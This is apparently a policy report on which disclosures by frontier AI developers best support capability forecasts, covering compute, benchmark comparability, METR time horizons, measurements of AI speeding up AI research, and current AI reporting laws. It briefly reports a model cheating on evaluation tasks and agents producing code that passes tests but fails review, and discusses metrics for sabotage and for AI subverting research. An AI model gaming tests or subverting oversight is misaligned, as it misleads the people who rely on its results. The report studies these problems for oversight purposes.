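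Spending understates growth in computing, though, because chips keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by a factor of about 1.6 in 2025, according to the later reports. If its prices followed the general trend, the amount of computing it bought rose by a factor of roughly 2.4. A rule should therefore cover FLOP, or hours of use by chip type, as well as dollars.

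Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of these to judge. It measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability as its methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3× to 60× a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years at the low rate and 2.8 × 10²² at the high one. A fixed compute threshold in a law will therefore correspond to a different level of capability every year, and nobody can say by how much that level will change.

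An accurate efficiency figure would change forecasts more than almost anything else, but no standard figure exists. A developer can get whatever figure suits it by choosing which old method to compare with its new one and which test to use. Rivals could also learn from the figure how much they stand to gain by finding out what changed. It seems better to ask for training compute and comparable test scores, from which outsiders can calculate efficiency. They can't do that now for closed models whose compute they have estimated from test scores, because the calculation would be circular.

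### Compute spent per answer

A developer can also raise a model's performance after training by letting it work longer on each question. Barnett calls this inference scaling and treats it as a second route to capability, alongside training compute. The first models built around it, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute since 2020, so someone who extrapolated from that series alone would have had no reason to expect the faster rise.

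A test score is hard to interpret without the compute used per answer, since a higher score could come from a better model or from more compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement is more useful because it reports time per task alongside scores. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The newer model took about half the time, so a longer run can't explain its higher score. Minutes are an imperfect measure of compute because faster chips also save time, so tokens and dollars per task would be better.

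This disclosure takes developers almost no extra work and tells rivals almost nothing they couldn't find out themselves. Developers already count tokens because they charge many customers by the token, and rivals can buy access to a released model and measure its token use.

### What makes test scores comparable

Two scores belong on the same trend line only if the tests behind them were alike in several respects, including version and scoring method. A score on OSWorld 2.0 can't be compared directly with one on the original OSWorld. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered some recent models' results by up to 20% although the models hadn't changed.

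Tools matter because an agent is a model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluator tries scaffolds on a small set of tasks, then runs the chosen one on the full suite. A developer with a better scaffold can report a higher score for the same model.

The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five tries 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Both figures are accurate, but a chart that mixes them would not show a reliable trend. METR runs each task six times and uses the success rate.

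Most charts date a model by its release, but the developer may have used it internally for months before then. At 14 index points a year, a six-month delay would make the frontier look seven points lower than it was. A rule should cover the dates the developer finished training the model and ran the test. Outside testing also has gaps that developers could fill. In spring 2026 METR had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record.

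Finally, the scores need to be produced under the same policy on cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on its tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The model's result depended heavily on which attempts the evaluators caught and how they scored them. A developer running its own tests would also have to decide how to score cheating, and it would have a stake in the result.

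### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests

Even perfectly comparable scores on one test cover only a few years, because models go from failing nearly every question to passing nearly every one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many tests into one scale. It borrows a method from exam grading, item response theory, and assumes that each model has one capability, C, and each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

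expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. No model needs to take every test. If older models took tests A and B and newer ones took B and C, the shared test B shows how much harder C is than A.

In an invented example, an easy test has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model 14 points more capable, which is a year of progress at the current rate, should score 97% and 60%. The index counts either increase as the same 14 points, although the easy test barely measures progress at this level and the hard one is in its most useful range.

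Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On trend, scores rise by two points in less than two months. The order also depends on the subject. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the software version. An overall score assumes that each model has one capability, which is clearly false in detail. The score could be quite misleading for someone worried about, say, automated hacking, but it seems good enough for tracking the general trend.

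For a disclosure rule, then, overlap in testing matters more than any particular test. If every developer ran several of the same tests on each new model, and kept running an old test for a while after adopting its replacement, outsiders could link results across developers and over time, which they couldn't do if each developer chose its own tests.

### Why METR's time horizons became uncertain

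METR tackles the same problem by measuring difficulty in human time. It pays experts to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task (where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates). It then runs the models and fits a curve to each one's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Both horizons measure how hard a task the model can complete, not how long it can work by itself, and models usually finish much faster than the human did.

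Fitting the curve requires both successes and failures. If a model solves most tasks of up to four hours and fails most tasks above eight, its horizon lies between the two. The suite described in March 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest, which left few failures to locate its horizon. METR (2026) says its error bars had historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. For Opus 4.5 they ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the range for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

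With so little data at the top, choices that used to be harmless began to affect the estimate. As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better performance, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer stretched to fit a few silly mistakes on easy tasks. Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that people were drawing large conclusions from 14 samples. With so few tasks in the range that matters, a developer could raise its model's horizon a long way by training it on similar work, without improving it generally.

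METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because errors that affect all models alike cancel out of a growth rate.

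A reanalysis titled *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves that matched past data equally well but gave different forecasts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of tasks for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look like a tenfold gain on the chart.

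These reanalyses were possible because METR publishes its code and results for individual runs. If a developer reported only "a 12-hour horizon", outsiders could not correct that number or compare it with others. A rule should have developers report their success rate on each task, identifying secret tasks only by type and length.

Longer tasks could supply the missing failures, but they are expensive. Timothy B. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. METR extended its suite in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgment. In one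 task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

Developers hold evidence that no outside test suite can replace, because they see models attempt real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures OpenAI and Google had released about tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' figures. The gap isn't purely measurement error in the benchmarks, since messy office tasks and tidy test tasks measure different things.

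### What RAND and METR would ask for

Two research organizations have proposed their own indicators. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), published by the US policy institute RAND, sorts what governments should watch into five domains. METR made its requests in its *Response to Request for Information*, sent to the US government in March 2025.

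| Domain in the RAND report | What RAND would monitor | Closest METR request |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Tests that reward generalizing over memorizing | None |
| R&D automation | Share of AI research tasks automated; AI's part in new research directions | Ratio of R&D spending on compute to spending on labor |
| Economic utility | Productivity, adoption and national statistics | Government surveys of automation in R&D |
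| Compute investment | Cost of training runs; whether more compute still brings more capability | Notice of training runs above a threshold |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests relevant to national security | Partial publication of critical test results |

METR returned to the subject in June 2025 with a post on what companies should share about risks from frontier models (METR, *Updates*). Its staff also contributed to STREAM, a standard for reporting how a developer ran its evaluations. In late 2025, the standard covered chemical and biological weapons (METR, 2025).

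RAND and METR both ask for information on compute, dangerous capabilities and the automation of AI research. Sarma and colleagues call this automation the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and think developers are best placed to track it. Neither RAND's table nor METR's response includes a request for parameter counts, token counts or data sources. The two organizations differ mainly on who would produce the evidence. METR wants more of it from developers, while RAND puts more weight on tests run by independent bodies.

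One objection to any such list is that it will go out of date. The standard example is MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. Timothy B. Lee notes that companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. RAND's own table went out of date faster. It puts frontier models well below expert level on the mathematics test FrontierMath, but later the same year OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that test's hardest tier.

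The objection is right about named tests but much weaker against categories. RAND's five domains still make sense, although some of its status notes no longer do. A rule could fix the domains and reporting conditions and let an independent body replace the tests each year, with the old and new tests overlapping for a period. Letting developers choose the tests would be a mistake, because a company could drop any test on which it trailed. Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy response, because models have passed many supposed milestones without anyone agreeing on what they meant. They prefer triggers for reassessment, such as models completing software projects that take several weeks.

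### The ranking

This ranking is for tracking capability trends, and a copyright regulator would want a different one. Training compute ranks only slightly above research compute, and research compute should move ahead of it if developers keep shifting work out of the final training run.

| Rank | Disclosure | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test results by task, with version, tools, attempts, dates and any overlap with training data | They move forecasts most directly and give rivals little to copy. Individual tests wear out, but overlapping ones keep the series going. |
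| 2 | Compute spent per answer | Scores are hard to compare without it, and developers already count it. |
| 3 | Training compute by stage | Outside errors are worth eight months to two years of trend. Wide bands would remove most of the error and protect most of the secret. |
| 4 | Research compute | It is hard to game and should keep its meaning, but outsiders can already estimate part of it. |
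| 5 | Algorithmic efficiency | It matters enormously but has no agreed baseline. Outsiders could calculate it from test results and training compute. |
| 6 | Token count | Outsiders can't estimate it well, but synthetic data and reinforcement learning have blurred what it counts. |
| 7 | Parameter count | It predicts capability poorly, and the active count reveals running costs. |
| 8 | List of data sources | It would barely change a capability forecast, and it exposes developers to rivals and lawsuits. |

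## Measuring how much AI speeds up a developer's own research

The AI research speed-up is the factor by which AI tools raise a developer's rate of progress over what it would be without them. Unlike test scores and compute totals, it describes the company rather than its models. The best public evidence dates from November 2026, when METR published an assessment of Anthropic, and OpenAI published figures about its own researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. AI's own contribution is smaller, perhaps a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence that would narrow that range.

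### Why forecasters want the number

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes whatever drives it will stay about the same. If AI doubles a developer's pace, a capability three years away on the old trend arrives in 18 months, or sooner if the pace keeps rising.

Whether the speedup keeps rising depends on a feedback loop that Davidson (2026) describes in *Updates from METR report*. More capable models supply more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable models. Davidson took METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips, because a shortage of computing for experiments could still weaken the loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is more alarmed. She works at METR but had no part in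 the assessment, and she thinks a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Outsiders can hardly see this speedup because they see only released models, and they disagree about what the public scores show. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) argues that scores for Anthropic's public models could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, and that the faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), thinks the public scores show the change well enough.

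The cause of a speedup is even harder to identify. A developer can speed up because it bought more chips, hired more people, found a better training method or used AI, and all four could produce the same trend on a chart. Only the developer has all the data needed to tell them apart: dated scores for unreleased models, research compute, headcount and records of how staff use AI.

### Time saved, output and progress

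People use "speed-up" to mean how much time AI saves on a task, how much more each researcher produces, or how much faster the models improve. Each number is much smaller than the one before it.

Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's week and AI makes it five times as fast. The same work would then take 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.68 of a week, so output per researcher would rise by a factor of 1.47. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 1.67.

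The effect on progress is smaller again, because labor is one input among several. Cotra's assumptions amount to roughly this formula:

P = w × √L + (1 − w)

P is the speed-up in capability progress, L is the speed-up in research labor, and w is the share of past progress that came from better methods rather than larger training runs. The formula uses the square root of L because it assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter equally, and that the amount of computing follows its previous trend. If w is one half, a fivefold gain on coding tasks, which corresponds to L = 1.47, gives P = 1.11, or 11% faster progress.

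Cotra instead starts from a doubling of progress and solves for L, which must be 9 if w is one half and about 6 if w is two thirds. She gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises her guess to about 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last, so labor has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. She calls this estimate very uncertain, and the formula is crude, but it shows why an engineer who reports a tenfold gain and an evaluator who reports a twofold one may be describing the same company.

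Output is an especially unreliable measure because its volume is easier to count than its value. On tasks from a 2025 trial of AI coding tools, AI agents often wrote code that passed the automated tests but rarely code that passed manual review, according to METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025). A developer that counted passing tests or lines of code would have overstated the agents' contribution.

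### Fourteen proposed metrics

In March 2026, before either company's figures came out, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Several of the team work at GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

| Group | Metrics | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behavior; yearly gains in compute efficiency | If a model needs half as much compute as last year for the same score, efficiency has doubled. |
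| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff report whether AI helps safety teams as much as teams working on capabilities. |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; share of AI-made work with defects; incidents in which AI subverts research | Time-tracking software shows how many hours go to checking AI's work. |
| Organization | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how compute is divided; compute's share of research spending; list of actions AI may take, and with what approval | A shift of compute toward running models internally suggests more automation. |

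The sabotage tests, misalignment tests, defect rates and subversion incidents concern whether people can still oversee the research, not how fast it moves. Compute efficiency is the metric closest to the rate of progress, but it has no agreed baseline and can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

To track how much automation has happened, Chan and colleagues consider researcher headcount, the division of compute among uses, and compute's share of spending relatively straightforward for companies to measure, although dividing up compute would first require a system for classifying its uses. To track oversight, they recommend starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and the list of actions AI is allowed to take. They also want companies to compare how far AI automates safety research and capabilities research, because safety research may be harder to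 speed up. They think governments should build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. The metrics they suggest for this are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute, and compute's share of spending. Nonprofit research groups could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, and could write the surveys and time-tracking software that companies would run.

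Even straightforward metrics can be ambiguous. If a developer spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff, compute's share of that spending is 75%. If the company doubles its compute spending the next year and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86%, although AI may have done no research. Headcount can fail to reveal automation, since a fast-growing company can automate a great deal and still hire. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation well and recommend interpreting several together. A rising compute share alongside stable headcount, more internal model use and more time spent reviewing AI's work would be hard to explain without automation.

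### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment drew on several of the same kinds of data. According to the fullest public summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

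According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw scores for unreleased models and the results of staff surveys, but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic ended that check before METR had reached a conclusion.

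The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with the rate since then. Bot Mutiny reports that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the noise within one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR concludes overall that the factor is about two, but wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3.

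Including models from every developer, not just Anthropic, lowered the factor from 1.9 to 1.4. The index fits all the scores at once, so adding other companies' models can change the scores of Anthropic's. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If benchmarks overstate the abilities of other companies' models, 1.9 is the better guide for forecasting Anthropic's progress, but if Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, 1.4 may be.

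The estimate also depends on which unreleased models are in the data. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* attributes the rise to 1.9 to the addition of recent internal models, so outsiders will need scores for those models to track this number.

Some of the remaining doubts are about the tests, which cover well-specified tasks with clear answers. METR says the link between these tasks and wider real-world ability is uncertain. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more of the tests, so the newest scores, which matter most for the slope, depend on fewer informative questions. On the research itself, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers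 described "signs of life" there.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, which is very hard to apply when results range from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Both judgments may be right, but a different analysis of the same scores would have given a different answer.

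### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers of METR's assessment from checking these judgments.

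If progress doubles partly for reasons other than AI, the speed-up from AI is therefore less than twofold. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the gain is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that gain, other factors account for the remaining 0.18, and the pace without AI's contribution would have been 1.18 times the old one. The AI research speed-up is then 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation for a pace of 1.4 gives 1.3. Both figures are relative to a period when Anthropic's researchers already used some AI, so the speed-up over working with no AI would be somewhat higher.

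Two critics think METR credited AI with too much. nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI, and nobody credited coding agents with it, since agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's trend steepened by about the same factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI and got the same one-time gain.

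This explanation fits the public data and METR's own view of late 2025 well. It's harder to reconcile with METR's judgment that AI is behind most of the acceleration now, but the public can't see enough of the reasons for that judgment to weigh the two. A one-time change in method would make the trend line steeper but still straight, whereas the line should keep bending upward if AI is driving the change and keeps improving. Another year of scores on a consistent scale would help considerably in telling which is happening, provided the tests still have questions that the models get wrong.

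Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different objection. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test them. In his model, software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A developer that triples both its labor and its compute triples its software progress. Tripling labor alone would multiply progress by 1.83, and tripling compute alone would multiply it by 1.64. After accounting for growth in these inputs, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. If the share were exactly 50%, the calculation above would give an AI research speed-up of 1.3.

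METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because experiments use compute that never goes into a final training run. Anthropic's quarterly compute spending roughly tripled between most of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but some of that spending went to serving customers, and research compute was already growing before October 2025. Growth in research compute could explain faster progress only if it sped up after that, and the public figures don't show whether it did.

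If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers productive enough to use them, then it would have bought fewer without AI, and the definition of the speed-up counts the chips' effect as part of AI's contribution. How the effect is attributed matters less to a forecaster than the total, but it matters a lot to a regulator, since Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's 80% suggests. Either way, a disclosed speed-up is hard to interpret unless the developer also discloses its research compute.

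### OpenAI's figures on real tasks

OpenAI measured this more directly by counting how often its agents finish the work researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) covers agent use, researchers' time and opinions, code, experiments and OpenAI's version of the capabilities index.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied even more by type of work than by length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

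A success rate can be converted into time saved, with some assumptions. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. At 23% success, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, which saves almost nothing. Doubling the success rate to 46% reduces it to 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on the half hour assumed for handing off and checking, which the published success rates don't include.

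The rates are also estimates by another AI system. OpenAI's companion piece from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains the method used at that time. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and the task's length was an estimate of how long a human would need. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, so if agents fail more often on those, the published rate is too high. In the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the unaided success rate for tasks of that length was less than half the total rate.

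The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and that changes over time. If they delegate harder work as agents improve, the rate could stay flat despite the progress. If they learn what agents do well and delegate mostly that, the rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. Splitting the results by task length and type, as OpenAI did, only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks of the same type can still differ in many ways.

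Naam compared time horizons based on benchmarks with those in company data and found a large and growing gap. One benchmark-based estimate for September put the best models' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon in OpenAI's own data, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Some of his critics suggested that real requests include impossible ones, which could matter a great deal at such a high success rate. If nobody could have completed 15% of the requests, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to score 80% overall. OpenAI could largely answer the question by publishing how often people fail at similar tasks.

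Spending on agents rose even faster than success. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI reports that the median had reached $2,400 by October. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These figures show how much researchers use agents and, to some degree, how much they value them, but not what the company gained. OpenAI's own cost is presumably below the list price, so its researchers have reason to use agents for work that a paying customer wouldn't find worthwhile.

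OpenAI also measured how long its agents ran. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agent and human hours are not equivalent, though, and several agents may be trying the same thing at once. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

Falling demand for help from colleagues is more modest evidence, but more persuasive. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers had little reason to stop asking colleagues unless agents were solving their problems. This shows that agents save time on troubleshooting,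 which is a real bottleneck, but it doesn't measure how much faster the models improve. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

OpenAI says the law should require it and other developers to report publicly on AI's role in improving AI. If a rule required this, the most useful addition to OpenAI's figures would be success rates on a fixed set of past research tasks, rerun on each new model. Using the same tasks each time would keep changes in which tasks researchers choose from affecting the results. Developers could publish the success rates but keep the tasks secret, which would reveal little to rivals.

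### Staff surveys and the 2025 trial

Surveying researchers takes much less work than any of this, but they may misjudge whether AI speeds them up. The best test of such self-reports is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

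The participants thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Even after doing the work, they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

An error of that size, a factor of 1.5, would reduce a reported twofold gain to about 1.3. It would matter less for the largest claims. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a gain of about 12 times, and dividing that by 1.5 leaves 8, which is still within her range of 4 to 9. But nobody knows whether the error stays at 1.5 when the claimed gain is ten times larger. The trial is good evidence that people judge their own speed badly, but it tested tools that are now very old, on developers outside the AI companies, so it is weak evidence about how wrong Anthropic's staff are today.

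METR tried to repeat the trial, but the method no longer worked well, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes. Many developers wouldn't take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI, and they are probably the ones AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say reliably how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by then, but its data give only very weak evidence of how much. The comparison between human-only and mixed teams that Chan and colleagues propose faces the same difficulty, because developers would be reluctant to join the human-only teams.

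Anthropic nonetheless relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed that argument and thought the survey provided little evidence. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer choices, and pointed to its earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and one answer is 5% of the result in a survey of 20 people.

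METR also had a more basic objection, which was that the argument focused on whether the model could fully automate research and so missed the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research long before then. By November, METR had concluded that this speedup was happening. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the February model was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

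A single average also hides how much staff disagree about the gain. One Anthropic survey of heavy AI users found a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, according to a discussion quoted in *wunan's Shortform*. A few very large answers must have pulled the mean up. A company could accurately publish either figure without the other.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research often rest on the wrong question. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, points out that asking how much AI speeds up current work ignores how AI changes which work people do. A researcher who now makes 50 charts a week instead of five may report a tenfold gain, even though the extra 45 charts were never worth making by hand. It would be better to ask how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to make the same progress. That question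 is harder to answer, and the estimates may be no more accurate, but they would be estimates of the right quantity.

Surveys are probably most useful for tracking changes over time. If staff always overestimate the speedup by the same factor, the error cancels out when the company asks the same people the same question every quarter and compares the results. The factor could drift as researchers forget what working without AI was like, so the survey should include some factual questions, such as whether an agent completed a specific kind of task last week without help. A developer that publishes survey results should give the exact wording, the number of people asked, the number who answered and the full distribution of answers.

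## What current AI laws require and when reports fall due

Four laws require frontier developers to report on their models, or will from January 2027: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. None of them makes a developer publish its training compute, its parameter count or how much AI speeds up its research. The EU's regulator can get the compute and parameter figures on request, along with details of the training data. The three US states mainly collect summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risks, and they keep what they learn about unreleased models out of public records.

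### Who has to report, and to whom

The state laws are nearly identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes Illinois as the third state to use the same template. All three laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, but the definitions don't mention compute used to generate training data. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller companies that cross the compute threshold still have to report serious incidents and publish a short description of each model they release.

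The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the US threshold, poses "systemic risk", and it adds stricter duties for such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

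The table draws on the Code and the three state texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; risk framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
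| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New state AI office | Emergency Management Agency | AI Office |
| Due at release | Public transparency report | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Full Model Report to the AI Office |
| Due on a schedule | Summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | Updated Model Report every six months for the most capable models |
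| Due after a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

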